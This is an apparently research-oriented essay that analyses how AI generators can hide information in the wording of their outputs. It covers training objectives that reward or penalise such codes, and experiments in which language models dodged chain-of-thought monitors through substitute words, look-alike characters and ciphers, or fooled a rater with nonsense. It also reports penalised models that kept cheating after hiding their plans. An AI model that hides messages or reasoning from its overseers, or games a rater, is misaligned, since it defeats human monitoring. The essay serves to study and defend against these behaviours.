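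The counterexample is steganography. The reporter could pass large amounts of information to the auxiliary model by varying the phrasing and syntax of its answers without changing what they mean. It could also use an arbitrary convention to answer questions people are unsure about, so that "yes" stands for something unrelated. The Alignment Research Center considered these channels essentially always available. For example, if a theory has 20 sentences and each has four equally natural wordings, the choice of wordings can carry 40 bits, enough to name four of the factory's pumps.

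Contestants suggested stripping out everything except the meaning, or asking only questions with a few possible answers, and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. A reporter could still encode a message in its choice of one complete, consistent story from the many that a person would find plausible. The judges' simplest example was what is happening on the far side of the moon, which no other answer depends on. They treated it as an additional pessimistic assumption that a network could do this with a feasible amount of computation, and gave prizes to proposals that failed only under that assumption. A theory about pumps also has many details that nothing else depends on, such as whether the seal or the gasket let the moisture in. A scorer that compares only meanings would not remove a message hidden in those details.

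A well-known case from image processing shows that training can produce a code. CycleGAN trains one network, F, to turn aerial photographs into maps and another, G, to turn maps into photographs. Part of the loss is the difference between the original photo x and the round trip G(F(x)). Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 photos and 1,000 maps, and noticed that the reconstructed photos contained detail that seemed to be missing from the maps. For example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back intact, although the map looked solid grey there. F had put the detail into the map as faint, fine-grained variation. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map, or saving it as a JPEG, disrupted the reconstruction. Noise that varied more smoothly across the image had little effect.

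Chu and colleagues point out that this is not so surprising, because many photographs correspond to the same map. An ordinary map therefore can't contain enough information to rebuild the photo, but the loss still penalised errors in rebuilding it. They also held G fixed and searched for small changes to a map that would make G produce a photo of their choice. A faint signal added to almost any map was enough, so G still responded to hidden codes when it was no longer learning. The change needed had shrunk during training, which they took as a sign that G was "cooperating". *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports the same problem. Flipping, rotating and recolouring the image in the middle of the cycle didn't stop the network from hiding information. Random noise helped somewhat, but the pictures lacked detail.

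Text is a narrower channel than an image. It has no faint variation to exploit, and gradients don't pass through sampled words as they do through pixels. The closest test so far is the natural language autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation from a target model. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning with the negative squared error as its reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

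The descriptions were nevertheless in fluent English. The researchers credit a KL penalty and the training before reinforcement learning, which used summaries that Claude had written of the text behind each activation to train both models. After this initial training, the reconstructions typically accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations. By the end of reinforcement learning, they accounted for 60–80%, and the descriptions still had the style of the summaries. We would like to know how much of the improvement came from content that a person would also get from the descriptions.

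In one experiment, the description of an activation from a half-written couplet mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the target model along the difference between the two activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor responds to the description's meaning, but it could also respond to other features of the text.

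*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the descriptions by having a monitor model score the true account of an activation against eight distractors for each of 40 conversations. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons when the distractors were accounts of other activations, but in only 56–64% (guessing would give 50%) when they were fluent rivals with one, two or four false claims. The paper's explanation is that reconstruction rewards whatever distinguishes one activation from another, not what distinguishes a true account of an activation from a false one. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related criticism.

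These results don't demonstrate a code, because picking one account from nine takes only about 3.2 bits, which a rough idea of the topic would supply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already found that descriptions often get the theme right but the specifics wrong, for instance by naming a king of the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. Still, a description can be useful for identification even when its individual claims deserve little trust.

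More training doesn't reliably help the human reader either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could reveal things such as that a hint had misled the target model or that it had silently made something up. Scores on all their tests rose early in training, but longer training could lower some of them. This pattern could come from a gradual shift towards content that only the reconstructor can use or from an increase in ordinary false details, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

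### A scorer that learns alongside the generator

In CycleGAN and the autoencoders, the reader learns at the same time as the writer, which removes the main obstacle to a private code. Suppose a generator writes theories for many factories and, by chance, puts the pumps first slightly more often when a factory has had many failures. A frozen scorer can't learn to use this correlation, but a scorer in training can, because it improves the predictions. Putting the pumps first then raises the score for those factories, so the generator does it more consistently and the correlation becomes stronger. The code develops through ordinary updates towards better prediction, without anyone designing it. The symbols in the Neural Theorizer get their meanings this way. Whether the same process could create a private code in the 2026 Scientist AI design is an open question, because the Explainer's statements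 contribute to the training of the Predictor that scores them.

Bengio and colleagues have two replies, one of which is built into the design. The Predictor assigns the probabilities, so the Explainer can't make it accept a false statement just by asserting it. The Predictor's target is also a probability given that a statement is true, not given that the Explainer chose to write it. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances should therefore lead to the same predictions. If the Predictor matched its target perfectly, the Explainer couldn't use word order to pass it hidden information. A real Predictor only approximates the target, so a code could still work by exploiting its errors.

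The other reply, semantic anchoring, gives in full the argument that a word with an altered meaning should be penalised. The Predictor has to handle the same words in many roles: as a hypothesis, as the content of what people have claimed, in paraphrases and translations, and alongside measurements that support or contradict them. The shortest way to represent all this is to give the words one meaning across these roles. A second, hidden meaning would lengthen the description, and Bengio and colleagues argue that it would have to bring a gain that outweighs this penalty. If "humid" meant "on the north side", the Predictor would make mistakes about weather reports, greenhouses and the factory's own hygrometers. Anchoring therefore penalises an altered meaning inside the scorer, whereas the prior in the previous section depended only on the text and could not penalise it.

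The penalty for changing a word's meaning depends on how widely the change applies. Suppose "humid" keeps its normal sense everywhere except in theories about this one factory. The Predictor then only has to store an exception. If that takes 30 bits and improves the fit by 0.05 bits per record, the exception gains 50 bits over 1,000 records, for a net gain of 20 bits. (These figures are again our own.) Workplaces also give common words local senses, but the people who work there know about them. So anchoring is a much better argument against a word changing its meaning everywhere than against a local convention.

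The argument also assumes that the network learns the shared representation that would compress the data best, and that the data is varied enough to determine the meanings. Bengio and colleagues list related assumptions, including that factual statements will dominate the best explanations and that the trained Predictor will not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement. They support these with informal arguments but no experiments, and say that anyone who builds the system should test them, for example with paraphrases and contradictions. They also don't plan to start the Predictor from a pretrained language model, so it would have to learn ordinary usage from its own training data.

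Their safety argument can hold even if meanings drift somewhat, because the disasters it covers would require many errors in the same direction. But one word with a local meaning is enough to mislead someone who reads the theories.

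## What reward maximisation and posterior sampling do with the choice of wording

Two generators with the same scorer can treat equivalent wordings differently, because reward maximisation favours the highest-scoring texts, while posterior sampling produces each text with probability proportional to its score. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, recommend sampling for scientific hypotheses. A score is usually an imperfect measure of what scientists want, so many good candidates are safer than a single best one. The choice between maximising and sampling also affects what a generator's wording can reveal.

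### Trajectory balance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. We write q(z | D) for the probability that the generator writes theory text z after reading the records D, and R(z) for the reward, which is prior times likelihood. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced a loss that trains a GFlowNet on whole texts:

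loss(z) = (log Z + log q(z | D) − log R(z))²

Z is a positive number that training adjusts along with the network. The general loss has one more term, because a GFlowNet that builds molecules can reach the same molecule by adding its parts in different orders. There is only one way to write a given text from left to right, so the term drops out.

We'll call the quantity in brackets the residual. In an example of our own, a theory text has a log2 reward of −40, the generator writes it with probability 2^−12, and the current estimate of log2 Z is −30. The residual is −30 − 12 + 40 = −2 bits. If the estimate of Z is right, the generator writes this text a quarter as often as it should. A training step therefore slightly raises both the text's probability and the estimate of Z, since the error could be in either. Training repeats this on many texts.

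If the loss is zero for every possible text, then Z × q(z | D) = R(z) for every text z. Summing both sides over all texts gives Z = ΣR(z), because the probabilities q sum to 1. Dividing by Z gives q(z | D) = R(z)/Z, which is the posterior. The proof requires zero loss on every text, including those the generator would rarely write. The training texts can therefore come from a source other than the generator, as long as every text has some chance of appearing.

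### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can have the same optimum because, as we saw, a log-likelihood reward with a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the prior also leads to the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the general form, where the best generator for a penalty of weight β is proportional to prior × exp(reward/β), and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof. Whitammer and colleagues found that the link is closer when a generator trains on its own texts, because the average trajectory-balance update then points in the same direction as the update that reduces the KL divergence from the generator to the posterior.

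Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, reward maximisation puts all the probability on the single best text, or on several texts if they tie. This happens even if the reward is perfect and the search has tried everything. When texts tie, the objective doesn't determine how the probability is divided among them, so the choice among them could carry a message.

These results describe generators trained to convergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a chosen distance from where it started. A generator stopped early has reached neither optimum, so we can infer less about it from the equivalence.

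### What happened when researchers trained language models this way

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes language models on latent reasoning, using a variant of trajectory balance that also compares parts of a text. Given a question and its answer, the model learns to write the reasoning that connects them, sampling it in proportion to the probability that the original model assigns to the reasoning and answer together. This closely resembles theory generation, with the reasoning as the theory and the answer as the data.

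In their simplest experiment, they asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Before further training, the model produced some numbers much more often than others. They trained one copy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, rewarding every valid number equally. It learned to give valid numbers but still favoured some over others, because equal rewards don't change their proportions on average. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to about 0.0001, from 3.37. The same reasoning applies to equivalent wordings when the scorer rewards them equally. The experiment used one prompt and a target that the researchers already knew, so it demonstrates the difference between the training methods but doesn't test whether a trained generator avoids hiding information in its wording.

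In another experiment, the model learned to solve sums with a calculator. After GFlowNet training it got 95.2% of three-number problems right, against 30.6% after PPO. The PPO model's texts earned high rewards but didn't contain valid calculator calls. The researchers attribute this to the reward, because the base model that supplied it couldn't tell good reasoning from bad. Maximisation found text that a language model scored highly and a person would call meaningless, although the text wasn't a code.

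Later work applied the loss to longer reasoning and larger models. *FlowRL* (2025) reports that on reasoning of up to 8,000 tokens, plain trajectory balance led to exploding gradients, meaning updates so large that training becomes unstable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, trace much of the remaining instability to the estimate of log Z, which must be learned from scratch within a few hundred updates. When they replaced the learned estimate with random noise, average accuracy on mathematics problems was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the learned estimate. They instead estimate log Z by averaging over the group of answers the model writes for each prompt, and report stable training on models of up to 235 billion parameters.

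The noise result is consistent with the algebra, because an error in log Z that is the same for every text cancels out of the average update when the generator trains on its own texts. The result also means that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model samples in the right proportions. A model can solve the same number of problems whether it picks among equivalent phrasings at random or according to a code.

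### Why an exact posterior sampler's wording carries no message

Suppose that the scorer's likelihood depends only on what a theory means. We can split a theory text into its meaning m and its wording w, and split the prior in the same way:

posterior(m, w | D) ∝ prior(m) × prior(w | m) × likelihood(D | m)

Now fix the meaning and compare its wordings. The factors prior(m) and likelihood(D | m) are the same for all of them and cancel, which leaves

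posterior(w | m, D) = prior(w | m)

An exact posterior sampler may choose different theories for different factories, but given a theory, it samples each wording with the same probability whatever the factory's records contain. The wording therefore carries no information about the pumps beyond what the theory's meaning carries, even for a model that can decode every convention. The same holds for any other secret in the generator's input, because the posterior doesn't depend on it.

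This also deals with part of a problem from the previous section, where a theory carried a message in details that nothing else depends on, such as whether the seal or the gasket let the moisture in. If the likelihood is the same either way, an exact sampler chooses between the seal and the gasket in proportion to their prior probabilities, whatever the records contain.

The result needs a prior that doesn't depend on the data, and a developer could easily get this wrong. Liu and colleagues, for example, compare the trained model with a reference model that receives the same prompt, which is sensible for mathematics problems. But if the prompt contains the pump records, the reference model's wording may already vary with them. Suppose it puts the pumps first in 60% of sentences about factories with many failures and in 40% of sentences about other factories. If both kinds of factory are equally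 common, each sentence reveals about 0.03 bits about which kind it describes. Perfect training would preserve this leak, because the penalty would keep the generator's word order at the reference model's frequencies. Hu, Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the prior of the reasoning from the question, without the answer.

Dividing by length can also break the result. To keep training stable, Liu and colleagues divide the log ratio between the trained and reference models by the number of tokens. They describe the effect as mild when all the texts have similar lengths. For two wordings of different length, however, zero residual under their formula means that the odds depend on how well the theory scores. Take wordings of 10 and 12 tokens, and a theory whose reward is 0.05 above log Z in one factory and 0.05 below it in another. In the first factory, the odds of the shorter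 wording fall by about 10% from their prior value. In the other, they rise by about 10%. (This is our own calculation from the formula.)

### Four wordings and a two-bit secret

Suppose that there are four ways to write the humidity theory, and that the prior gives them these shares:

- "Pumps fail more often in humid rooms": 0.4
- "In humid rooms, pumps fail more often": 0.3
- "Humid rooms have more pump failures": 0.2
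- "Pump failures are more common where the air is humid": 0.1

The factory has four wings, and the secret is which wing had the most failures. If each wing is equally likely, the secret contains 2 bits. A generator could send it by assigning a different wording to each wing and always using that wording when that wing is the answer. If the wording has prior share p, the generator's KL divergence from the prior is log2(1/p). For the four wordings, this is 1.32, 1.74, 2.32 and 3.32 bits, an average of 2.18 bits.

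We can split this average into two parts:

average KL = information sent + KL(overall use of wordings ‖ prior)

Here the information is 2 bits. The other 0.18 bits arise because the code uses each wording a quarter of the time, while the prior favours some over others. Since a KL divergence is never negative, a message of b bits always requires at least b bits of KL. A careful code can reach that minimum. To send one bit, the generator could choose between the wordings with prior probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 for "yes" and between those with 0.3 and 0.2 for "no", keeping the prior proportions within each pair. The KL is then exactly 1 bit. Counting how often each wording appears across all factories would reveal nothing unusual, but the code still increases the training penalty, because the penalty compares the generator with the prior separately for each factory.

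Under a posterior objective, the two-bit code lowers the training score by 2.18 bits and brings no benefit if the scorer's output depends only on a theory's meaning. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the code lowers the score by only 0.22 bits.

A generator that maximises likelihood alone gets the same reward for all four wordings, so the objective neither rewards nor penalises sending the secret. A developer might instead maximise prior times likelihood to find the single best theory, without trying to cover the others. The best text then always uses the wording with a prior share of 0.4, and the two-bit code lowers the average score by 0.85 bits. This penalty depends on the wordings having unequal priors. It would disappear if all four had a share of 0.25, while a posterior sampler would still lose 2 bits.

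### When the scorer also responds to wording

The likelihood can depend on wording when a language model does the scoring, especially if the scorer learns alongside the generator. In that case the likelihood no longer cancels, and the share of each wording becomes proportional to prior(w | m) × likelihood(D | m, w). Reward maximisation and posterior sampling then both favour the wordings that score well.

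Reward maximisation changes the choice of wording more than posterior sampling does. Suppose the scorer has learned to associate each wording with one wing, and using the matching wording raises the log likelihood by 3 bits. A likelihood maximiser uses the matching wording every time and sends the full 2 bits. A posterior sampler multiplies the matching wording's odds by eight, which raises a share of 0.2 to 0.67 and a share of 0.1 to 0.47. The sampler still often uses a different wording, so a reader who knows the code learns about 0.65 bits per theory.

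With a gain of only 0.01 bits, the maximiser's optimum is unchanged, because it favours the higher-scoring wording however small the advantage. The sampler's share for the 0.2 wording rises only to about 0.201. Posterior sampling therefore protects strongly against a scorer that is slightly sensitive to wording, whereas maximisation can turn the same sensitivity into a full code. Sampling helps much less if the scorer responds strongly to wording.

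### What imperfect training lets through

No real generator has zero loss on every text. Suppose that log Z is exact and that, for each possible secret, every text the generator might write has a residual within δ nats of zero. (One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits.) The KL divergence from the generator to the posterior is the average residual over the texts it writes, so it is at most δ. As the four wordings showed, a message can't contain more information than the generator's KL divergence from the prior, and the same argument works with the posterior in place of the prior. One theory can therefore carry at most δ/ln 2 bits about the secret.

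If δ is 0.1 nats, the limit is 0.14 bits per theory. That is too little to be useful in one theory, but over 1,000 theories it adds up to 144 bits, enough to name 14 of the factory's pumps.

The limit is much lower if the residuals are equally small for texts the generator never writes. A theory can then carry at most about δ²/2 nats, which is 0.007 bits when δ is 0.1, or 7 bits over 1,000 theories. The two limits differ because a generator can also convey information by avoiding some texts. For example, it could avoid a different tenth of the available wordings for each secret and use the rest in their usual proportions. Every text it does write would then have a residual of only about 0.1 nats.

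Omissions are also why log Z has to be exact. If the generator always uses the 0.1 wording when the fourth wing had the most failures, and its estimate of Z for those records is ten times too low, the two errors cancel. The loss is then zero on every text the generator writes, even though the wording reveals the secret. The estimate that Liu and colleagues use has the same problem, because it averages over texts that the model wrote itself. Training on texts from other sources helps. Hu, Jain and colleagues mixed the model's own texts with texts from a more random version of the model and stored texts from earlier in training. The loss would be very large on any of these that used one of the three missing wordings.

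In practice, developers see an average loss over some sample of texts and not the largest residual. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, worked out what the average guarantees. If s is the mean squared residual in training, then for text generation their theorem gives

KL(generator ‖ posterior) + KL(posterior ‖ generator) ≤ 2√(C × s)

C measures coverage and is large when the texts on which the generator and the posterior disagree are rare in the training sample. It is infinite when some of those texts can never appear in the sample. An error in log Z that is constant across texts cancels in this sum. If s is 0.01 and C is 1, the two divergences add up to at most 0.2 nats. If C is 10,000, the bound is 20 nats, which guarantees almost nothing about a sentence with four wordings. The researchers say that coverage still needs checking in real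 systems, particularly those with neural networks.

A rare code can also add little to the average loss. If one generator's residuals are all 0.1 nats, its mean squared residual is 0.01. Another generator might be perfect for 999 factories out of 1,000 and send the full two-bit secret for the remaining one. With log Z exact and the generator's own texts as the sample, this second generator has a lower loss, about 0.0025, despite its working code.

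We also can't infer from a low training loss how the generator will behave in new factories, where the records may be unlike those it trained on. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, found that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on fixed data or on samples from another source, although their implicitly learned reward was robust to such changes. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) tested whether networks could reconstruct parts of the reward withheld during training, and trajectory balance did slightly worse than an older loss that compares one step at a time. Neither result supports extending a residual bound from familiar factories to unfamiliar ones. The bound has to hold for the records at hand, under every secret that someone might want to keep.

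All of these limits also assume that the generator doesn't control the random choices in sampling. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2023) defines steganography as perfectly secure when texts that carry a message have exactly the same probability distribution as ordinary texts. The sender achieves this by using an encrypted message to make choices that would otherwise be random. A generator could do something similar if it wrote several drafts and chose which one to submit, or if it could read the random seed used in sampling. Its probabilities would match the posterior and the residuals would be zero, but the wording would still carry the message.

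### Chance correlations and the dispute over the KL penalty

So far we have asked whether an objective would reward an existing code. The blog post *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* describes how one could arise without anyone intending it. It considers models that reason in several written steps, where the first step has information that later steps lack. A hypothesis generator and its scorer are in a similar position, since the generator has read the records and the scorer has to predict them from the theory.

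The post calls the freedom to choose among equivalent wordings the "null space" of natural language. At first, the model's choices there are random with respect to the task. The model is then trained on the texts that did well, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model. Some of the random choices will happen to correlate with success and with useful information, so training strengthens them. The post predicts that the KL penalty will push these correlations into the null space, on the assumption that they add nothing to the penalty there.

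Suppose a generator writes 20 theories about one factory and five of them score well. By chance, four of those five put the pumps first. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of everything in the high-scoring texts, including the word order, which had no effect on the scores. If the score depends only on meaning, the next batch is as likely to undo this change as to add to it. Under likelihood maximisation, nothing corrects the proportions of the different wordings, so they drift, and they may drift differently for factories with many failures and factories with few. Trajectory balance corrects them, because an overused wording has a positive residual. But a scorer that learns alongside the generator can turn such a chance difference into a code, as described in the previous section.

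Training only on successful texts can strengthen this effect. If each text is kept with a probability equal to its likelihood and the generator learns to imitate the kept texts, one round multiplies the generator's distribution by the likelihood. After ten rounds the distribution is proportional to prior × likelihood^10, the same as with a KL penalty of weight 0.1. A small advantage for one wording therefore grows with every round unless something else counteracts it.

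One commenter on the post objected to the claim about the KL penalty because the penalty compares probabilities, not meanings. If the original model uses two phrases equally often and the trained model always uses one of them, the KL divergence rises, even if people think the phrases mean the same thing. The post's author agreed, but replied that hiding information still raises the divergence least where the original model is most uncertain. Learning the task also raises the divergence, so nobody could tell how much of the rise was due to a hidden message.

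The commenter then argued that changes in content would be easier to learn than odd phrasing, because language models are much more certain about grammar than about ideas. Another commenter doubted that a model would have reason to hide a useful fact when it could just state it. The author replied that hiding a fact helps when stating it openly would be improbable under the original model. By the end, the author regarded these as questions for experiments.

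The formula from the four wordings settles part of this. The commenter was right that any choice of wording that carries a message has a KL penalty, since a message of b bits adds at least b bits of KL. The author was also right about where the penalty is smallest. One bit of message adds exactly 1 bit of KL if it selects between two equally common phrases, and 3.3 bits on average if one of the phrases is used 99% of the time, as a grammatical form might be.

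Whether a code pays for itself then depends on how much it helps the scorer. Suppose that the scorer already predicts the records as well as the theory's meaning allows. On average over factories, a b-bit message about the records can raise the log likelihood by at most b bits. If the KL penalty has weight 1, the code costs at least b bits and can at best break even. With a weight of 0.1, it costs as little as 0.1b and can bring a net gain of up to 0.9b. The commenter's objection therefore holds for a penalty of full weight, and the author's worry is justified for a weak one. (This calculation is ours and doesn't come from the discussion.)

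A generator trained this way can also score higher by hiding a fact in its choice of wording than by stating it. Suppose that adding the clause "most of them in the north wing" increases a theory's description length by 20 bits under a language-model prior. Choosing among four wordings conveys the same two bits of information but adds only 2.18 bits. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty for the clause is 2 bits, which cancels its gain, while the penalty for the coded wording is 0.22 bits, which leaves most of the gain.

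The table shows what each training rule does with a message carried by wording alone. It assumes that the prior hasn't seen the records and that training reaches its optimum, except in the row on repeated imitation.

| Training rule | Scorer reads only the meaning | Scorer also responds to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise likelihood | Tolerated | Rewarded, however small the gain in likelihood |
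| Maximise prior × likelihood | Penalised if it needs less probable wordings; tolerated if their priors are equal | Rewarded if the gain exceeds the loss in prior |
| Imitate successful texts over many rounds, with no KL penalty | Tolerated; chance differences can build up | Rewarded, more strongly with each round |
| Maximise log likelihood with a KL penalty of weight β below 1 | Penalised by at least β bits per bit sent | Rewarded if the gain exceeds β times the KL cost |
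| Sample from the posterior (trajectory balance, or a KL penalty of weight 1) | Penalised by at least 1 bit per bit sent | Rewarded if the gain exceeds the full KL cost; at best tolerated if the scorer already predicts as well as the meaning allows |

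## Experiments in which language models learned to encode text under an overseer's penalty

The calculations so far show which codes an objective favours, but a network still has to find them during training. The closest evidence comes from experiments on language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning helps the model reach a better answer, much as a theory helps the scorer predict the records. In some of these experiments, a monitor reads the reasoning and deducts reward for content it flags, which is the overseer's penalty.

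A model can avoid such a penalty in several ways. It can substitute wording that anyone can still follow, such as "times" when the monitor forbids the multiplication sign. It can use a visible cipher, in which arbitrary symbols stand for the forbidden content. Or it can use true steganography and hide the content in an ordinary-looking answer.

What the model uses the text for also matters. In messaging, the model already has a value, such as a user's age group, and only has to pass it on. In hidden reasoning, it works something out step by step, reading back each hidden result to get the next one.

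### Early attempts to send one bit to another model

In 2023 Fabien Roger reported two failed attempts in *Some negative steganography results*. For the first, he fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on film reviews that each began with a random label, "red" or "blue". GPT-2 then completed new reviews, and a second model, BERT, guessed the colour from the text without the label. GPT-2's reward was the accuracy of BERT's guesses. There was no overseer, so GPT-2 could have used obvious hints. BERT took ten training steps for each of GPT-2's 200 steps, but it never guessed better than chance.

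Roger ran two controls. In the first, he rewarded positive reviews instead, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write them. In the second, some of the original reviews contained words related to their colour, and GPT-2 learned to use those words more often while BERT learned to rely on them. The models could therefore strengthen an existing correlation, but they didn't create a new one.

Ryan Greenblatt ran the second experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each prompt contained a request and the user's age group, either under or over 40. A second copy of the model learned to guess the age group from the answer alone. Greenblatt fine-tuned the first copy to imitate answers that led to a correct guess and in which GPT-4-Turbo saw no obvious hint about age, then repeated the cycle. This is the repeated imitation of successful texts from the previous section, with an overseer as a filter. With the filter, performance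 levelled off after about six rounds, and the guesses were never significantly better than chance. Without it, the model often used obvious hints and accuracy rose above 70%.

These failures are only weak evidence that such codes are hard to learn. Roger says he ran the experiments quickly, over a couple of days, and each round of the second experiment used only 500 examples. A commenter objected that neither experiment included a setup known to produce a code, so a flaw in the training could explain the failures. Greenblatt suspected that his own training procedure had such a flaw.

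In 2024 Yohan Mathew and colleagues rewarded a sender model and a receiver model for doing well on a task with biased labels, where knowing a person's demographic group helped the receiver. The sender learned to convey this information past an overseer, even when another model paraphrased the text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* cites this as the demonstration that such messaging can emerge from reinforcement learning against a monitor.

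It is less clear how well the sender hid the information. In a note added to his post, Roger says that people could easily understand the learned codes. He suggests that the information may have had a more natural connection to the text to begin with than in his own experiment, and that the training setup was also better. Karpov, who has surveyed this literature, calls the result dog-whistling, meaning a suggestive choice of words with no second text hidden in them.

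### Penalising strings in the reasoning

Baker and colleagues had shown in 2025 that penalising a model's visible plans to cheat could remove the plans from its reasoning without stopping the cheating. But they had not shown whether the remaining text still did any of the work. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues took up this question in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. They trained small models on three tasks, with a reward of the form

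reward = task reward − penalty for forbidden strings

The monitor was a program that searched the reasoning for strings on a list, so it could not judge what the text meant. Nobody told the models to use a code. Each model used its own reasoning to reach its answer, so no second model had to decode the text.

In the arithmetic task, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, multiplied pairs of numbers such as 234 and 789. When the researchers banned only the asterisk, the model learned to write "times". When they also banned "times" and several similar words, it switched to a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. Finally, they banned about 70 alternatives suggested by another language model, and it used a character that looks almost exactly like an asterisk but has a different character code. The model multiplied in the same way throughout and only replaced the banned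 terms with others that a person would understand.

*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* describes the same arithmetic and coin-flip experiments in more detail, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds a logic task with made-up nouns, in which the monitor penalised the word "tumpus" and the model learned to write "tumpsus" instead.

The coin-flip task offers fewer synonyms. The same Qwen model had to name the side a coin ended on, given its starting side and whether each flip left the same side up. The monitor penalised "heads" and "tails", and later their initials. In successful runs the model wrote other letters instead, which varied from run to run. In one run it used look-alike characters for H and T.

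Skaf and colleagues tested whether the model used these letters by writing the start of its reasoning for it. Across 320 problems, the model got 98% right both without intervention and when the researchers supplied only the neutral opening "Flip 1:". When they added one of the code letters, the same letter for every problem, accuracy fell to 55% or 56%. A fixed letter is wrong in about half of the problems, so we'd expect roughly this accuracy if the model reads the letter and continues from it. The neutral opening didn't lower accuracy, so interference alone doesn't explain the drop.

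The control shows that the model uses the letters, but it doesn't show that the letters are arbitrary. Skaf and colleagues say that the letters had no existing connection to the words they replaced. However, a commenter on the more detailed account suggested that S and D, which appeared in several runs, could stand for "same" and "different". Karpov objects to calling this steganography because no other text conceals the message, and a monitor could ask the model what each letter means. Skaf and colleagues use a broader definition, under which reasoning is steganographic if the monitor doesn't detect it and its particular words help the model solve the task. Under our definition, the coin-flip result is a visible cipher.

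The model also needed a lot of help to find this cipher. The researchers phased in the penalties after the model had learned the task, and used settings that kept its outputs varied. They deducted 2 points from any response of 30 tokens or fewer, because the model could otherwise avoid the penalty by barely reasoning. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so it did little to keep the model close to its original wording. Even so, only one of the three final runs learned both to solve the task and to avoid the penalty. A run could stall even when replacing a single letter would have raised its reward.

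### Substitution of names the monitor had never penalised

The third task tested whether a model would apply what it had learned to new strings. Skaf and colleagues gave GenPRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, short stories and questions about what the characters knew or believed. They rewarded correct answers and penalised character names in the reasoning. The test stories also included names that had not appeared in training. Every 96 training steps, the researchers ran the model on the test stories and checked its reasoning for substitutes for the names.

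The model used fewer names in both sets of stories, and substitutes appeared in both almost as soon as the penalty began. It had therefore learned something about names in general, not just replacements for the ones it had seen. The substitutes included nicknames, initials, other people's names, generic nouns, Chinese transliterations, an unexplained "Raz" and some nonsense syllables. Most were word substitutions that a reader could work out, and some were closer to visible ciphers.

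The evidence that the model relied on these substitutes to reason is weaker than the evidence for the coin letters. Task scores fell when the model had almost stopped using names and recovered as it used more substitutes, which suggests that the substitutes helped. But the prefilling test covered only the coin task, and this model could already answer many of the questions before training. Its use of real names also levelled off well above zero. In one published example, the model treated a name in the question as a typing error and reasoned about a different character.

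The researchers first added the task score to the score for avoiding names, but the model ignored the questions and wrote random words that weren't names. They then combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

Skaf and colleagues note that a program that matches strings is much simpler than the monitors developers might use, and that names are an unusually well-defined class. They also can't always explain why the model chose a particular substitute, although the penalty explains why it moved away from certain strings. The experiments show that a model penalised for using particular words can replace them while keeping the same method, and can also replace words that were never penalised, but they don't show that a model can hide its reasoning from a person.

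### A separate attempt with mathematics

In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* (2025), Roger later tried to train a model to reason in a visible cipher while solving ordinary mathematics problems. He rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for correct answers to problems from a set of 7,500, and for reasoning that didn't look like mathematics or normal English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the illegibility on a smooth scale, so that partial progress would earn some reward. Roger told the model in the prompt that its reasoning could be weird and didn't have to be understandable. The task was easier than steganography in one respect, because the reasoning didn't have to look innocent.

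The model learned to exploit the first version of the rater by putting a long stretch of nonsense before readable reasoning. Roger then used a stricter prompt that made the rater judge only the most mathematical-looking lines. Against this rater, the model produced illegible text. The longest runs lasted about 4,000 steps and generated roughly a billion tokens, ten times as much training as the model had needed to learn the exploit. The model was only slightly more accurate than with no reasoning, and this gap didn't grow during training. Its accuracy never came close to that of a model with short readable reasoning.

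Roger cautions that the model was small and that he didn't try a full range of settings against the stricter rater. One commenter predicted that a model would need to be ten to a thousand times larger to develop such a code. The result still shows that an incentive to encode is not sufficient for a model to learn to do so, even with a billion tokens of training.

### Passing on a message compared with reasoning through hidden text

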